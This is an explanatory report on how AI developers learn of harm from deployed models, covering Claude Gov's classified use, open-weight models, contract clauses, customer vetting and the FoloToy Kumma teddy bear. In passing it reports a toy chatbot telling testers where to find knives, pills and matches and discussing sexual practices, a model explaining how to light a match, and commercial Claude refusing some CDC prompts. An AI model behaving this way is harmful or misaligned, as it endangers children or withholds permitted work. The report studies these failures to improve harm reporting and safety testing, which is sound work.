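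According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic only supplies the model to the department or its main contractor. It can't see the department's prompts. Once the model is in place, Anthropic can't access it, change it or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a safeguard that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the safeguard can't block anything. The usage policy for this work banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means to enforce either ban or check whether the department complied.

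Much of this comes from a statement by Anthropic's head of public sector business, and the company had an obvious interest in showing that it couldn't interfere. Still, the government offered no contrary evidence. It had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but later told the court that it feared a tampered update and that real-time access was not its "true concern".

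Some feedback does reach Anthropic. Before a new Claude model goes into use, the department and the cloud companies test it on prompts that imitate real tasks, and Anthropic responds to the department's comments and requests. The department chooses what to pass on. Apart from the argument over usage restrictions, Anthropic had "only ever received positive feedback" about Claude's performance from its government customers. Claude may have made no serious mistakes, or it may have made some that nobody noticed or that nobody could describe to a supplier without revealing secrets. Anthropic has no way to tell which of these happened.

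By contrast, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic became aware of this and worked with partner companies and the government to fix it. So a developer can learn about a fault through intermediaries. But a refusal is about the easiest fault to report, because the user sees it at once and can't finish the job until somebody fixes it. The customer who received the pharmacy chatbot's clear, polite answer had no such obvious reason to complain.

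Armed forces have stronger reasons for secrecy than any commercial customer. A military planner's prompts could reveal targets, informants or the date of an attack, so each additional reader increases the risk to lives. Armed forces also fear depending on a supplier that might object. Military planners worry about discovering during an operation that they can no longer use a tool, according to Albergotti's (2026) report for the news site Semafor, *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*.

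### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes its model's parameters has no account to monitor. If the pharmacy downloaded such a model and ran it on its own server, the pharmacy would be both deployer and host, and the only record of the conversation would be on that server. The developer couldn't suspend the pharmacy or withdraw a faulty version. It could publish a better version, but the pharmacy would decide whether to install it.

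A deployer can instead rent an open-weight model hosted by a cloud company, but the company may not monitor it the way it monitors closed models. AWS stores flagged traffic to OpenAI's models under a rule that exempts four of them, all from the open-weight gpt-oss family.

When others download and run a model, its developer learns about harms only from what people choose to tell it and what it can find in public. A deployer may post a bug report on the page where it downloaded the model, a researcher may publish a test, or a newspaper may investigate an injury. Download counts are a poor guide to use, since one download can serve a million people or none. Companies also modify and rename open-weight models, so even a careful report may not mention the original.

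Open weights do make one part of an investigation easier, because anyone who has the prompt can run it through the same model without the developer's permission and see whether the fault recurs. But Neumann and Singh point out that access to the model doesn't reveal the software around it, so somebody investigating the father's bleed would still need the pharmacy's help.

Some deployers run a model themselves mainly because they don't want the developer involved. A hospital that does this can keep every patient record on its own premises, and can continue using a version it has tested even if the developer changes its terms or goes out of business.

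### The arrangements compared

The answers in this table refer to the model developer.

| Arrangement | Sees inputs and outputs | Knows the deployer | Knows the end user | Can suspend access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API, standard terms | Yes, and stores them for a limited time | Yes | Only as a code, if the deployer sends one | Yes |
| Own API, no human review | Software only | Yes | Only as a code, if sent | Yes |
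| Own API, zero data retention | Only while answering | Yes | Only as a code, if sent | Yes |
| Cloud host such as Bedrock | No | Not from the traffic | No | No, but the cloud company can |
| Reseller using the developer's API | Yes, mixed with other deployers' traffic | Often only the reseller | Only as a code, if the reseller passes it on | The reseller's account, or one user if codes exist |
| Classified system such as Claude Gov | No | The department or contractor, but not each use | No | No, but it can stop supplying new versions |
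| Open-weight model on the deployer's hardware | No | Only if someone reports it | No | No |

Deployments often fall under several rows at once. For example, a defence contractor may build software on a model that runs in a cloud company's classified data centre, and the developer then faces the restrictions in all three rows.

### Claude and the capture of Nicolás Maduro

Such a combination became the subject of a public dispute in early 2026. On 3 January, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In mid-February, Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the military had used Claude during the operation, not only to prepare for it. Axios couldn't confirm what Claude had done, or whether the military had used it through Palantir, which builds data software for the Pentagon and partners with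 Anthropic. According to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*, The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude through Palantir. Albergotti likewise traces Claude's presence on officials' screens to Amazon's top-secret cloud and Palantir's platform, though he thinks it played no meaningful part in the capture. Anthropic would not say whether anyone had used Claude in any particular operation.

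According to the table, Anthropic could not have learned of this use from its own systems, and nobody on either side has suggested that it did. Accounts of what happened next differ. A senior official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its software in the raid. According to SAN's summary of the Journal's report, an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir how the military had used it, which would mean the employee already knew or assumed that it had been used. Albergotti reports that the conversation took place during a regular check-in between the two companies, where a senior Palantir executive got the impression that Anthropic disapproved. He says the executive then told the Pentagon.

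Anthropic called that account false and said it had not discussed the matter with any partner "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated the denial when the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, raised the claim with him in person, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). One would expect routine technical discussions at a regular check-in, so both sides could be describing the same meeting and disagreeing about what somebody said or meant in it.

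The lawsuits narrowed the disagreement but did not settle it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said that an unnamed Anthropic executive had commented to a software vendor, questioning the use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's record did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task, the task's legality or something else. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use. Nobody disputes that, before the department acted against Anthropic, Amodei told it the company had no objection. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), describing the appeals court's opinion, reports that Anthropic also suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. What Anthropic knew about the operation before the press reported it is still not public.

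A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had complied with its usage policy in every case. The company could see neither prompts nor risk scores, so it can only have based that confidence on the contract, what the department and its partners said, and public information.

Asking for more information also carried a risk. In a memo of 2 March, Michael cited the questioning of the operation as one of several reasons to treat Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", a label that bars a company from certain defence work. He also objected that Anthropic had sought "an approval role" in operations. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either of the two bans. Anthropic would have learned directly about particular uses of its model through those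 calls, but the department counted the proposal against the company.

In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation the department had given Anthropic, holding that a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by asking probing questions. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a broader law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and the case was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority found the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that would have allowed any lawful use, so the conversation with Palantir was a minor part of the government's case. Even so, other developers that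 depend on an intermediary to learn how a customer uses their models may now hesitate to ask.

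## What contracts and usage policies require deployers to report

Anthropic's standard business terms do not require customers to report harm caused by their products, and neither did the agreement OpenAI published in May 2025. Both companies did require customers to report unauthorized access to their accounts. A similar duty to report harm would reduce a developer's need to ask customers about it.

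### How the rules reach a deployer

Most small deployers accept a standard contract online. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* take effect when a business accepts them or first uses the service, whichever happens earlier. They incorporate several other documents, including the usage policy, so a customer that breaks the policy also breaks the contract. OpenAI used much the same structure in its agreement of May 2025. (A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, so OpenAI's current customers may have somewhat different duties.)

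Anthropic can change its terms by posting a new version 30 days in advance, so it could introduce a reporting duty for every customer on standard terms without negotiating with any of them.

Each developer holds the deployer responsible for all activity under the deployer's account, and OpenAI's agreement expressly included activity by the application's users. Anthropic's usage policy also applies to people who reach its models through authorised resellers, according to the summary in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*.

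Large customers may get different terms. OpenAI said in an August 2026 statement about the coding tool Cursor that it typically uses custom contracts with large partners. Some of these contracts may well require the customer to report harm, but they are rarely public, so outsiders would not know.

### Five kinds of clause

Five kinds of clause affect what a developer learns about an application: prohibited uses, duties to add safeguards, duties to monitor the application or give users a way to complain, duties to notify the developer, and the developer's rights to investigate, suspend or terminate.

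The most familiar terms prohibit certain uses. Anthropic's usage policy lists prohibited uses, and its main terms also ban building competing models and reselling the service without approval. OpenAI's 2025 agreement banned illegal uses, uses that violate other people's rights, attempts to bypass safety measures, and use by minors without a parent's or guardian's consent.

Foundation model developers have different rules on products for children. Google forbids the use of its Gemini API in products for under-18s, according to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. OpenAI lets toymakers use its models but forbids products that exploit, endanger or sexualise minors. A talking bear for six-year-olds would therefore break Google's rule whatever it said, and Google could act on the product description alone. If the parents had agreed, the bear would break OpenAI's rule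 only if its conversations were harmful, so OpenAI would have to find out what it told a child.

Safeguard clauses require deployers to take precautions before and during a launch. Anthropic's customers must judge whether the model's answers suit their purpose and whether a person should review them first. They must also warn users that factual statements may be false and need independent checking. Anthropic's usage policy adds requirements for high-risk consumer products and guidelines for chatbots, agents and products for minors. OpenAI made customers "solely responsible" for evaluating the accuracy and appropriateness of the output. These clauses can prevent harm, but they don't require deployers to report anything to the developer. For example, a deployer that finds in testing that the model omits safety warnings can add its own filter without telling the developer.

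Neither contract has a clause on monitoring or complaints, which might require a "report a problem" button or a monthly review of a sample of conversations. A sensible deployer will still monitor its end users to some extent, because it is responsible for what they do. OpenAI could also ask it to suspend an end user who broke the rules. But a deployer looking for misconduct may pay little attention to users who come to harm.

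Anthropic's customers must cooperate with "reasonable requests for information" that support compliance with the usage policy. Anthropic can ask them to verify who they are and what they use the service for. This is the closest either contract comes to giving the developer an audit right, but it doesn't entitle Anthropic to inspect a customer's records. The audit clause in OpenAI's agreement let the customer ask once a year for the latest independent audit of OpenAI's security.

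Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer or one of its users is breaking the rules. It can also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. OpenAI could suspend a customer if the customer broke the agreement, if the law required it, or if there was what the agreement called a "Security Emergency". It could terminate the agreement if the customer went out of business or failed to remedy a serious breach within 30 days.

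The table gives the clause numbers. It leaves out the usage policies, which add prohibitions and safeguards.

| Kind of clause | Anthropic, Commercial Terms (as published in November 2026) | OpenAI, Services Agreement (May 2025, sections 1–14) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | D.2, D.4 | 3.3 |
| Safeguards | D.3 (assess outputs, warn users) | 4.3 (assess outputs), 3.3(c) (parental consent) |
| Monitoring for harm, or a complaint route for users | None | None |
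| Notice of a security problem | D.5 | 3.1 |
| Notice of a usage policy violation | None | None |
| Notice of harm to end users | None | None |
| Notice of a legal claim | K.4, if the other side must cover it | 13.4, if the other side must cover it |
| Answering questions about use | D.2 | No general duty |
| Suspension | I.3 | 8.1, 8.2 |
| Termination | I.2 | 11.2 |

Some other developers may require more reporting than these two. A deployer may also have a legal duty to report an injury to a regulator, regardless of its contract.

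### Intruders, lawsuits and injured users

The duties to notify are narrow. Anthropic's customers must tell it promptly if they believe their account has been compromised or is under an attack that could affect the service. OpenAI's customers had to report unauthorised access to their account or to OpenAI's services. Such clauses protect the developer's systems and protect the customer from unauthorised charges. They apply to security problems whether or not anyone is hurt, and they don't require a customer to report a fatal answer from a secure account.

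Neither contract requires a deployer to report violations of the usage policy, whether its own or its users'. OpenAI's *Business Terms* of November 2023 came closer by requiring customers to report any unauthorised access to or use of their account or the services. An end user who broke the usage policy was arguably making unauthorised use of the services, which the deployer would have had to report. The 2025 agreement left out the words "or use of", which makes that argument much harder. Even the older wording would not have covered a user who was harmed while using the application as intended.

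Deployers notify developers of some lawsuits, but mostly those about intellectual property. Anthropic promises to defend a customer against a claim that its authorised use of the service, or the resulting output, violates someone's intellectual property. The customer must notify Anthropic promptly, and can lose the protection if a delay seriously damages the defence. OpenAI made a similar promise, but neither company promised to defend customers against personal injury claims. These clauses therefore give a deployer a good financial reason to forward a photographer's legal claim quickly, but no reason to forward one from a customer poisoned by the chatbot's advice.

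When an injured person sues the developer instead, the developer notifies the deployer. OpenAI's customers had to cover its costs from third parties' claims related to their applications, even if they had broken no rule, and OpenAI had to notify the customer of any claim it wanted covered. Anthropic's clause is narrower, applying only to claims about data that customers or their users submit and about uses that violate Anthropic's rules. In both cases, the developer has already learned of the harm from the injured person's lawyer by the time it contacts the deployer.

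### What happens to a voluntary report

Deployers can report harm as feedback. Anthropic leaves this to the customer's "sole discretion" and may use the feedback without any obligation to the customer, so a deployer that reports harm this way has no contractual right to a reply. In its agreement, OpenAI did not guarantee that it would correct defects. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's usage policy also gives an email address where individual users can report harmful or inaccurate outputs.

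The most useful part of a report is usually the conversation, and the contracts limit what the developer may do with it. Anthropic treats a customer's inputs and outputs as that customer's confidential information and may not train models on them. OpenAI could use its customers' inputs and outputs to enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but needed a customer's explicit agreement to use them to improve its services. Both companies may use feedback much more freely.

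It isn't obvious which of these rules applies to a transcript that a deployer attaches to a complaint. In the pharmacy case, the chain might send the developer the conversation about ibuprofen, expecting the developer to learn from it, but the developer's lawyers might decide that its engineers can't use it. The chain could avoid this by stating in writing what the developer may do with the transcript, including whether the developer may show it to other deployers.

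OpenAI's 2025 agreement also barred either party from making public statements about their relationship without the other's written permission. Without that permission, a deployer risked breaching the contract if it announced whose model had given the bad advice. Anthropic's terms contain no such ban, and they allow Anthropic to name its customers publicly unless a customer opts out.

### What developers ask before they grant access

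A developer that doesn't require reports could at least ask customers at the start what they plan to build. In early 2026 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested how much five developers ask, and it published the results in March as "Not for Kids. Found in Toys."

PIRG's testers signed up for developer access at OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic under the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", da Costa reports. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that the first four companies asked "no substantive vetting questions" and wanted little more than contact and payment details. Anthropic was the exception, because its sign-up process included questions about the planned use and about whether the product was meant for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

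PIRG mainly objects to the difference between the companies' rules for their own chatbots and their rules for other businesses. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their chatbots, and Anthropic requires users to be at least 18. In an email to supporters, reposted in *AI chatbots aren't for kids* (markmgiese, 2026), PIRG complains that a toymaker can still buy access to the same technology and put it in a toy if it adds its own safeguards.

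OpenAI replied that its policies on minors bind every developer who uses its API, that it acts against developers when it finds violations, and that it runs classifiers to help protect minors. It had earlier said that toymakers were responsible for keeping children away from unsuitable content. PIRG had tested what happens before a toy starts sending requests, so its findings are compatible with OpenAI's account of what it does afterward.

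PIRG's bears never reached a child, so the test can't show whether OpenAI's classifiers would have caught a harmful toy on the market. The test also didn't show what Anthropic does with the answers it collects from applicants. Applicants can lie, and honest ones may not yet know what they will build. Many new accounts presumably belong to people who only want to try something out, and checking each one by hand would be slow and mostly pointless.

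Still, a question on a form takes little effort to add, and the answers could be useful later. RJ Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, told Landymore that if she were a developer, she would want a list of everyone who had said they wanted to make a product for children. A developer that heard about one toy giving children dangerous instructions could then write to all the other toymakers the same day and apply stricter classifiers to their traffic. Without the list, it would have to work out from the requests which of its customers make toys.

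Google's policy shows the weakness of banning a use without asking customers about it. Google prohibits the use of its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five AI toys whose sellers claim to use Gemini. Some of those claims may be false, since a famous model's name helps to sell a toy. Weak vetting may also undermine suspensions. Michigan Public (2025) reported that OpenAI cut off the toymaker FoloToy in November 2025 for violating its policies. A suspended company could try to return under another name with a new email address and payment card.

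### OpenAI and Cursor

A developer may know a large customer well and still doubt that the customer will follow its rules. OpenAI had supplied models to Cursor, a popular coding assistant, for nearly four years when Elon Musk's SpaceX acquired it. The price was $60 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor*.

On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it "cannot be confident" SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It gave two reasons. Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Both companies are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of breaking any rule.

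OpenAI could do this because its custom agreement with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited period after a change of owner. It proposed to shut off access on 12 November, 76 days later, which it described as the longest notice the contract provided for. Until then, Cursor would keep the models it had but get no new ones. OpenAI mentioned its forthcoming model Astra, and wrote that more capable models made it more accountable for how customers use them.

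The standard agreement of May 2025 would have given OpenAI less freedom. Sections 1 to 14 had no clause on a change of owner, and a customer that had not breached the agreement could normally expect OpenAI to continue the service until the end of the term. Anthropic, by contrast, could end a standard contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason.

Safety was probably not the only motive. SpaceX owns a competing model developer, and The Information described the decision as an escalation of the feud between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. But the case does show that a developer can end its contract with a customer it no longer trusts, though it then loses whatever it was learning through that contract. OpenAI's statement doesn't mention inspecting Cursor's records or requesting regular reports, either of which might have helped it find out whether its fears were justified.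 OpenAI acknowledged that the decision would most affect the programmers who used its models through Cursor.

### A harmful product that breaks no rule

All these powers are easiest to use against a customer that has broken a rule or seems likely to. Suppose instead that a chain of DIY shops builds a shopping assistant on Claude under Anthropic's standard terms, tests it, warns users to check its answers and offers it only to adults. (The pharmacy chatbot would be a less clear case, because health advice may fall under the usage policy's extra requirements for high-risk products.)

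A customer asks a shop's assistant how to stop the cold draught from a grille in his living room wall. The assistant recommends a cover plate and sealant. The grille supplies air to a gas fire, so when he seals it, the fire burns badly, and he and his wife are hospitalised with carbon monoxide poisoning. After they recover, they complain to the shop.

None of Anthropic's clauses requires the chain to pass on the complaint. Home improvement advice is an ordinary use, and the chain has given the warning that D.3 requires. Nobody has broken into its account, so D.5 doesn't apply. Anthropic could ask the chain for information under D.2, but only to support compliance with the usage policy, and it has no reason to suspect the chain of violating that policy.

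The chain could choose to report the case to Anthropic under two clauses. It could send feedback under A.3. If it wanted compensation from Anthropic for the damage to its business, it would have to send a notice of dispute under J.1 before going to arbitration. It would have little to gain from seeking compensation, because Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and generally limits its liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months.

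If the couple sue the chain, the chain does not have to tell Anthropic, since Anthropic's promise to defend its customers covers only intellectual property claims. If they sue Anthropic, it will learn of the poisoning from their lawyers. Anthropic might ask the chain to take over the defence under K.2, arguing that the claim relates to the question the chain's customer typed.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement would also have allowed the chain to keep quiet. OpenAI's 2023 terms differed in letting OpenAI suspend a customer to prevent a "credible risk of harm" to a third party, even if the customer had broken no rule. OpenAI could have used that clause once it knew about the sealed grille, but nobody was required to report the grille to OpenAI.

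A developer could require deployers to forward any complaint that alleges a serious injury, whoever was at fault. A duty modeled on D.5 would depend more on the deployer's opinion, because D.5 requires a deployer to promptly notify Anthropic if it *believes* that someone has compromised its account. If the same trigger applied to answers that contributed to a death or a hospital stay, the chain's managers might sincerely believe that a customer who ignored the warning to check the assistant's answers had only himself to blame, and so conclude that they had nothing to report.

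## Reports from users, researchers and watchdog groups

Other people can report a harm even if the deployer keeps quiet about it. The couple with carbon monoxide poisoning could write to the model developer, a researcher could test the DIY chain's assistant, and a consumer group could publish what it found, all without the chain's permission. They do need to know which company made the model and how to reach someone there who will read the report.

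### Buttons, mailboxes and bug bounties

Many chatbots have a feedback button under each answer. In ChatGPT, the button sends the user's rating to OpenAI, which trained the model. In the pharmacy's chatbot, a button would send the rating to the pharmacy, and the developer would see it only if the pharmacy passed it on.

People can describe harms in their own words through abuse forms and safety mailboxes. Anthropic's usage policy gives an address for reporting harmful or inaccurate outputs, which anyone can use, including people who came across Claude inside another company's product. A form that asks for an account name or a link to the conversation is less helpful to people like the daughter in the pharmacy case, who has neither. Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many companies offer researchers only an email address. They want an interface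 where people can report anonymously and stay in touch with the company while it reproduces and fixes the fault.

Two other routes come from computer security. A vulnerability disclosure policy sets out what researchers may test, how to report a fault and what the company promises in return. A bug bounty pays them for the kinds of fault on a published list. Longpre and Appel point out that developers that include AI in their bounties often restrict them to security faults. When OpenAI launched its bounty in April 2023, it excluded the content of the model's answers unless the problem also had a verifiable effect on security. Google set up a separate reward programme for AI in October 2025 and also excluded harmful content, which it asked people to report through the feedback tools in its own products. Anthropic began paying for some safety faults in 2024, but it was looking for universal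 jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many dangerous topics. Companies revise these lists, but at launch none of the three programmes would have paid for a report of an answer that left out a warning about ibuprofen.

| Route | What it usually accepts | What it usually leaves out | Could the pharmacy's customer use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback button | A rating, sometimes a comment | Anything that happened after the answer, unless the user types it in | Only to reach the pharmacy |
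| Abuse form or safety mailbox | Harmful or wrong answers | Little, but the sender has to supply the details | Yes, if she knows who made the model |
| Vulnerability disclosure policy | Security faults, sometimes other faults in the model | Ordinary bad advice | In principle, though companies write these policies for specialists |
| Bug bounty | Faults on the company's list | Most wrong or harmful answers | Very unlikely |

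### Finding out whose model it is

The daughter's biggest problem is that the pharmacy's website doesn't name the model. Asking the chatbot may not help, because the pharmacy can instruct it to give only the chain's name, and models sometimes misidentify themselves.

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, the consumer group that later tested how developers vet new customers, ran into this problem when it bought four AI toys in 2025. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) report in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* that the maker of the Miko 3 robot named no model on the box or the product page, though a Google case study seemed to imply that Gemini helped filter the company's products. Curio, which makes a talking rocket, listed OpenAI and Perplexity in its privacy information among the companies that might receive a child's data, but didn't say which models the toy used. Unlike these researchers, most parents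 don't know what to look for or have time to read the small print.

Even a toy label that clearly names a model may be wrong. PIRG later found more than 20 toys on sale whose makers claimed to use OpenAI's models. Some sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or also claimed to use Google's models, according to *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, NBC News Clone's rewritten copy of an NBC News article.

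A model developer may not know whether a product uses its models. The Chinese company Alilo advertised its Smart AI Bunny as running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. In December 2025 PIRG published a video of the bunny discussing what "kink" means. OpenAI then said that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain, but it was still investigating whether Alilo used its API (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). The toy could have reached OpenAI's models through a reseller or under another company's account, or the advertisement could have been false. If a parent had complained to OpenAI about the bunny, OpenAI would not have found Alilo among its customers.

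### The FoloToy teddy bear

The best-documented case of an outside group reporting a deployer's product to a model developer involves Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but owners could choose another model through a web page.

PIRG's researchers asked Kumma and two other toys about dangerous objects, drugs, sex and violence, and held some conversations for up to an hour. The fourth toy could not stay connected to the internet. In its default setting, Kumma told them where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. In short conversations it gave a little information about adult topics and then tried to change the subject, but its safeguards failed in longer ones. After a researcher mentioned "kink", the bear listed sexual practices and asked which would be the most fun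 to explore. In other conversations it brought up role play between teachers and students without prompting. Kumma was using GPT-4o in all of these conversations. When the researchers switched it to Mistral Large, from the French developer Mistral, it explained step by step how to light a match.

Some later coverage mixed up the two models. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* attributed the advice on finding knives, pills and matches to Mistral's model, but PIRG's report attributes it to GPT-4o. The difference matters because OpenAI could do nothing about the match-lighting instructions, which came from Mistral's model.

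The researchers were adults who deliberately steered the conversations, and they thought a child unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way. So PIRG had found a flaw, and had not shown that the bear had harmed a child. Events then moved quickly:

- 13 November 2025: PIRG published its report. It had already asked OpenAI what it thought of other companies using its models in children's products.
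- 14 November: OpenAI confirmed to PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy "for violating our policies", according to Landymore, in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children*. Harding also dates the suspension to the day after the report, though OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) places it in the following week. A PIRG statement of the same day noted that FoloToy had taken the bear off its website, according to the South China Morning Post's *Singapore firm’s AI teddy bear returns after raising eyebrows over sex fetishes*.
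- By 19 November: FoloToy, which had at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, had stopped selling its whole range of AI toys. Its chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN that an internal safety audit was under way, as CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025) reported.
- 24 November (25 November in Singapore): FoloToy announced that it was gradually resuming sales after "a full week of rigorous review". According to Must Share News' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension*, it added that it was the only one of the three toymakers to have suspended sales voluntarily.
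- 27 November: the news agency AFP found Kumma on sale at its old price, according to The Star's *AI teddy back on the market* (2025).
- 12 December: Harding reported that PIRG had retested the bear, which no longer taught children about kinks or how to light matches. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* quotes PIRG as calling it "better behaved".

PIRG's report worked as a feedback channel. It identified the product, the default model and the words the bear had used, and the bear's answers had improved within about a month. But this required a group with the money to buy the toys, the patience to talk to them for an hour and the press contacts to make the findings hard to ignore. Rory Erlich, who co-wrote the report, asked how many other examples were still out there.

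Shops can act on a whole category of products without knowing which models those products use. In December 2026, Amazon began removing many AI toys from its store and announced stricter controls on new ones (Ulanoff, 2026, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*).

### What OpenAI knew before PIRG's report

Before the report came out, OpenAI told PIRG that it monitors its services for breaches of its rules and offers deployers tools for spotting harmful content. It suspended FoloToy only after the report. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's monitoring missed the bear's conversations, or flagged them without leading to a suspension, and that PIRG's findings prompted OpenAI to act.

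The public record does not rule out other explanations. OpenAI may already have warned FoloToy, or may have begun investigating when PIRG first contacted it. OpenAI has not published the terms of the suspension, and it has not said when it first had concerns about FoloToy or whether any parent complained.

It's also unclear how the conversations looked to OpenAI. If FoloToy's software sent its requests straight to OpenAI, the text of PIRG's tests went through OpenAI's systems. If the system prompt described a teddy bear for small children, a classifier could reasonably have been expected to flag an hour of sexual role play. But FoloToy gave no age range for Kumma, and the toy had no setting for the user's age. If the system prompt didn't mention children either, the same exchange could have looked like an adult talking to a chatbot with a cuddly persona. The advice on finding knives would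 have been even harder to notice, since adults also ask where people keep kitchen knives.

FoloToy told PIRG that it used its own moderation system instead of OpenAI's filters, Futurism reported, so OpenAI's tools for deployers made no difference in this case. PIRG had complained in its report that outsiders could not tell whether deployers have to use those tools, or whether they do.

### Which model Kumma used after the suspension

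In late November, FoloToy's web page for choosing a model offered two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and Landymore concluded that OpenAI had apparently restored the company's access. Neither company answered his questions. But in the same week, FoloToy said on its website that Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to The Star and the South China Morning Post.

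In December Wang told NBC News that the toys ran partly on GPT-5, but OpenAI told the same reporters that FoloToy was still banned (both quoted in the blog post *AI toys for kids*, 2025). Harding's December article describes the bear as using GPT-4o mini, and FoloToy says its toys do not depend on any single provider by default. In March 2026 FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1, and OpenAI again told PIRG that it had not restored access.

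OpenAI's two denials are better evidence about the ban than a menu on a toymaker's website, so the suspension probably stayed in force. That doesn't establish which model answered the children. Coze is a service for building chatbots, and its name doesn't identify the model behind them. Landymore lists three possibilities that PIRG's findings leave open: FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened a new account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. In the last case the GPT-5.1 label would still be wrong, because OpenAI had not released that model's parameters. An intermediary could also have supplied the model without telling OpenAI which toy it was for, in which case both companies' statements could be true.

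The public evidence shows only that FoloToy moved away from GPT-4o as its standard model, used Coze for at least some of its service, and kept advertising OpenAI models that OpenAI said it was not supplying. The bear's better behaviour could have come from a different model, from FoloToy's new filters, or from both. If it came from the filters, other toys that use GPT-4o may still have the fault that PIRG found.

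### Why other products may share a flaw

A flaw transfers when it also appears in other systems. Applications built on the same model often share its flaws, as in the earlier example of the 100 deployers. Models that other companies adapt from an open-weight model can also inherit its flaws.

Flaws can also transfer between models from different developers. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, use similar methods to teach them to refuse harmful requests, and test them in similar ways. A weakness in a shared method is therefore likely to appear in several models, even if their bad answers differ.

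Kumma's safeguards weakened in long conversations, for example. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows, and PIRG had seen a similar decline when it tested chatbot "therapists" on Character.AI, a different company's platform. A report sent only to FoloToy would have missed at least two other companies that needed to know about the problem. However, the other two toys that PIRG tested held up better, and one of them barely remembered anything from one question to the next. Application developers can therefore protect users from some flaws that they cannot repair.

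### One report for every affected company

Longpre and Appel summarise a 2025 proposal for dealing with flaws of this kind. They and 32 co-authors, from fields including machine learning, law and security, observe that researchers often report a flaw to only one developer, or don't report it at all. They propose a standard reporting form, legal protection for researchers, and a central body to distribute the reports.

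The proposed flaw report describes a reproducible fault, whether or not it has hurt anyone. It includes the system's name, the time of the test, steps to reproduce the fault and the policy that the fault breaks. Tags help the recipient decide what to repair first. For faults in a model's answers, the report also includes how often the bad answer appears. A model may give a dangerous answer once and a safe one the next nine times, so a single screenshot is weak evidence of how urgent the problem is.

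PIRG's findings on Kumma would fill in most of the form, including the toy, the model, the questions and the answers. The main thing missing is how often the toy gave bad answers. The researchers noticed that the toys answered the same question differently at different times, and they describe their examples as a sample. With a count, such as 14 bad answers in 20 long conversations, OpenAI could have repeated the test after a fix and seen whether the number fell.

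Researchers also need to know that a developer won't sue them for testing its models. A developer's terms may ban "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and read broadly, those terms could cover ordinary safety tests. The proposal asks developers for a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the developer's published rules for testing. Developers have some reason to be careful, since an attacker caught extracting dangerous information could claim to be a researcher. Published rules help developers tell the two apart, for example by limiting what a tester may do with the results.

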